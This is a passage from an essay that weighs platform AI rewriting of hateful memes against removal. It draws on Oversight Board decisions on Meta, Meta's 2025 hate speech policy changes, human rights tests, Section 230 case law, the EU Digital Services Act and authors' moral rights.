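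The Board's majority suggested that Meta show more prompts asking people to reconsider their language before they post. Meta already had a similar notice for posts that might break its rules. Over 12 weeks in 2023, users who received it deleted their posts more than 20% of the time, though that figure doesn't show how many then posted something milder.

If Facebook had itself replaced the Polish word, the meme, which was viewed roughly 170,000 times, would have made the party look more polite than it was. The minority wanted both posts to stay up, partly because they thought voters should have full access to what parties tell them. That argument applies at least as strongly to rewriting a party's language as to removing its posts.

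The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) deals with a clip from *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the clip labelled the men Barcelona and Real Madrid and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a monkey emoji. This is close to pure multimodal hate, because the scene and the club names are each harmless alone. Meta's classifier found no violation, and a routing error sent the post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese.

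The Oversight Board decided that the clip had to be removed and that a label or warning screen would not adequately protect people. Deleting the emoji would have achieved little because the monkey is in the film. For more ambiguous posts, the Board encouraged measures that let users correct themselves. It had asked for such a feature two months earlier in *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech*, in wording that allowed that Meta might have dropped its existing notice.

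### A rule that changed in January

On 7 January 2025, Meta revised and renamed its hate speech policy, as a marked-up comparison in its *Hateful Conduct* shows. Meta dropped an explicit ban on calling transgender or non-binary people "it". Sharma and Patil used that word to show how a one-word edit could make a friendly pun dehumanising. Meta also removed "I hate" and "I despise" from its examples of forbidden expressions about a group, and began to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

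"Migrants are thieves" broke Meta's rules in December 2024 but no longer does. The Oversight Board explains that Meta moved accusations of lesser crimes into a category that gives migrants no protection. "Karvonians are thieves" still breaks the rules because it insults a nationality. An automated corrector that followed the policy would have rewritten the sentence about migrants before the change and left it alone afterwards.

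Meta applies its current rules to everything on its platforms, including old posts. In the Squidward case, the Oversight Board accepted removing old posts on this basis, but not penalizing users for posts that the rules allowed at the time. If Meta rewrote posts instead, it could change the words of a 2020 joke in 2026 and leave the author's name and the original date on it. If Meta later relaxed the rule, it could restore the original joke only if it had kept a copy.

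The Oversight Board criticised Meta's policy changes in April 2025, when it published decisions in 11 cases. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior human rights check. It made 17 recommendations. In a decision on videos about transgender people, the Board objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new policy, arguing that rules must be neutral to be legitimate. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta declined to commit to any substantive change. The Advocate points out that such recommendations aren't binding. The word is still in Meta's policy.

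Meta told the Oversight Board that it now generally removes hateful posts after reports from users or trusted organisations, and no longer on automated detection alone, except in crises. In an April 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta said that more advanced AI would work alongside its classifiers and human reviewers. In *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, the Board counts 73 recommendations still in progress in May 2026, some of them since 2023.

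A platform that waits for reports acts after people have seen the original post. If it rewrote the post then, two versions would circulate, with the original in screenshots.

### The argument against sanitising

A platform that removes a meme silences its author. Rewriting the meme without asking also attributes other words to the author. Someone who reads the rewrite may well believe the author said them, whereas nobody would believe the author said something else on seeing a gap in the conversation. This false attribution is a separate wrong, even if the new words are kinder and funnier.

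The rewrite also hides prejudice. A Karvonian looking for a flatmate might check an applicant's posts and find only jokes about group projects. Other readers misjudge the author too, and people who would have argued with the insult don't know it was made. Researchers who count hateful memes might report that hatred is falling when only its wording has changed. Removal also hides the prejudice, but it doesn't add a friendly post to the data.

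Karvonians have no duty to read insults so that society stays well informed, and many would prefer not to see them. That is a reason to let each Karvonian choose, as rewriting on display does, rather than choose for everybody.

Defenders of rewriting can offer four safeguards. How well they work depends on where the rewrite happens:

| | Before posting | In transit | On display |
|---|---|---|---|
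| Consent | From the author, for this wording | At most to general terms of service | From the reader only |
| Visible notice | The author knows, readers usually don't | Warns readers that the wording isn't the author's | Reminds readers of their own setting |
| Access to the original | The author has it | Restores the evidence and the insult | One click away |
| Appeal | Unnecessary if the author can refuse | Usually too late for a joke | Unnecessary for the reader, who can switch it off |

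If users consent to a rewrite before posting, that answers the charge of false attribution, provided they are free to refuse. Users whose memes will be deleted unless they accept the new caption have little choice. Even willing authors sometimes approve text that misrepresents them, as the experiments with British writers showed. Rewriting before posting may also hide prejudice, but people have always been free to reconsider a remark before making it.

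The safeguards for rewriting memes in transit conflict with each other. As on Roblox, a notice doesn't show readers what the platform removed. If readers can open the original, they can find out, but the rewrite then does little more than a warning label would. Letting only the author and independent researchers open the original would protect targets better, but ordinary readers wouldn't know what was removed. None of these safeguards works against a platform that rewrites memes covertly.

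A reader who has asked for memes to be altered when they are displayed to her is unlikely to mistake the new words for the author's, but the people she sends a screenshot to might. The altered picture should therefore include a notice, placed where cropping it out takes some effort.

### Is rewriting really the milder measure?

The Oversight Board judges restrictions on speech by a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The rule must be clear and accessible (legality), the aim must be legitimate, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds states, but Meta has promised to respect human rights under separate UN principles for business.

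A secret rewrite fails the legality part of the test. In the two-buttons case, the Board found that the platform failed this part just by giving the user the wrong reason. An announced rewrite could pass if the platform told authors which part of its rule they had broken and published that rule, rather than leaving its definition of hate only in a model's prompt.

Protecting people from discrimination is a legitimate aim, but the Board has held that protecting them from offence alone is not. Under the test, a tool that corrects hateful memes is therefore easier to justify than one that makes adults' rude language polite. Children's platforms have further reasons to restrict language.

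Necessity is the most difficult part. A restriction must be able to protect people and be the least intrusive measure that does so. The Board's majorities have rejected labels for the worst memes because labels leave the hateful content up. A good rewrite would remove that content and keep the rest of the post. In the Squidward case, a minority wanted Meta to show publicly that removal was the least intrusive of its many tools. Someone arguing for rewriting as another tool could cite both the majorities and the minority.

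A rewrite that the author hasn't approved is hard to call milder than removal, even though more of the post survives. Article 19 protects the freedom to express an opinion, and the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 interprets it as also protecting the freedom *not* to express one. An unapproved rewrite interferes with both freedoms, since it stops the author from saying one thing and presents them as saying another. Offering a rewrite before posting, which the author can decline, is clearly milder than removal.

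### American law: whose words are they?

No court appears to have ruled on a platform's use of AI to reword a user's meme, so this section applies statutes and older cases to that situation.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court explained that a website that corrects spelling or removes obscenity keeps its immunity if the edit is unrelated to what makes the text illegal. It loses its immunity if it deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because the edit creates the libel.

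Suppose the photo of the half-built bridge shows a builder's sign, and the corrector changes the caption to "Obrek & Sons build everything this way". The meme no longer attacks a nationality, it still makes sense, and it may be as funny as before. But if Obrek & Sons is a competent firm that stopped work because public money ran out, the caption may be defamatory. By the reasoning in *Roommates*, the platform would probably be liable as an author of the new accusation. It would probably keep its immunity if the corrector had only failed to remove a libel that the user wrote. No court appears to have decided what happens when the user reads the model's caption and chooses to post it.

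Section 230 protects platforms that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. That might cover hiding a meme's original caption, but it doesn't obviously cover writing a new one. The statute's list of what protected software may do includes filtering, digesting, reorganising and translating content, but not rewriting it. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics would go beyond that list. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

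A platform could also claim that rewriting is its own editorial expression. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content. (This Moody was then Florida's attorney general, not the writer who criticised Roblox.) The Supreme Court sent both cases back for fuller analysis, but the majority explained that the First Amendment can protect selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed as expression. It did not consider changing the posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a human still makes an editorial choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a language model decide what counts as hateful. Nobody has answered her question, and a corrector makes it harder because the model also picks the new words.

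*Moody* protects platforms from the government but does not settle what they owe their users. Relying on it could also backfire, because a platform that insists a caption is its own expression weakens its claim that someone else provided it. One federal appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok's recommendations in 2024, although another upheld Facebook's immunity for its algorithm in 2025. A new caption is much more clearly the platform's own work than a ranking is.

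The misquoted author would have trouble suing for libel, because a libel must damage someone's reputation and most rewrites would make the author look better. The change in meaning could still count as a knowing falsehood. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that altering a quotation can amount to knowing falsehood if it materially changes the meaning, as turning an insult into a harmless joke does.

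### European law: reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users procedural rights. Under Article 17, a service that stores users' content must give them specific reasons when it restricts the visibility of a post for being illegal or against its terms. It must state the rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and not to resolve them by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding.

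The Act mentions removal and demotion but not rewriting. Replacing a caption should still count as a restriction because nobody can see the old one, though no court appears to have confirmed this. If it counts, a notice saying only that the text has changed won't satisfy Article 17. A suggestion that the author freely accepts is probably not a restriction, and neither is a filter that a reader installs.

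A platform that rewrites memes may also lose its protection from liability under the EU's Digital Services Act. A service that merely transmits messages is protected only if it does not "select or modify" what they contain. The rule for services that store posts has no such condition, but the Act's preamble excludes from protection any information developed under the provider's own editorial responsibility. No court appears to have decided whether that includes a caption written by the platform's model.

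### An author's right to a bad joke

Authors in many countries also have moral rights, which protect their connection with a work even after they sell it. Under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, an author can object to a distortion that would harm their honour or reputation. The American moral rights statute covers only certain works of visual art, such as paintings and signed prints in small editions, so it does not protect ordinary memes.

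In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), Monty Python obtained a US court order against a network that had cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme, partly for commercials and partly to remove material it considered offensive. The judges found that the edited version probably infringed copyright and misrepresented the group's work, though one thought a clear notice would have prevented the misrepresentation. A 2003 Supreme Court ruling weakened the reasoning on misrepresentation. Monty Python had also not given the network permission to make the cuts, whereas platforms' terms usually include permission to modify what users post.

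British law includes a separate right against false attribution. The politician Alan Clark used it in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had published spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The paper named the real writer, but the judge found the credit too inconspicuous. A platform that relied on a small "edited" label could run into the same problem.

A meme's creator might not be able to use either right. A five-word caption may be too short to count as a work. In many countries, the creator would also have to argue that replacing a hateful joke harmed their reputation. A professional satirist might succeed if their name appeared over a replacement caption such as "Teamwork builds bridges!"

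The photographer may have a better case than the person who wrote the caption. In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Flemish politician's parody of a comic-book cover, in which the people picking up scattered coins wore veils or had dark skin. The court held that if the parody was discriminatory, the comic's rights holders had a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated with it. Most memes use somebody else's picture, so the photographer of the half-built bridge might object to the original joke about Karvonians and welcome the correction. No court appears to have weighed a photographer's wishes against a caption writer's in such a case.
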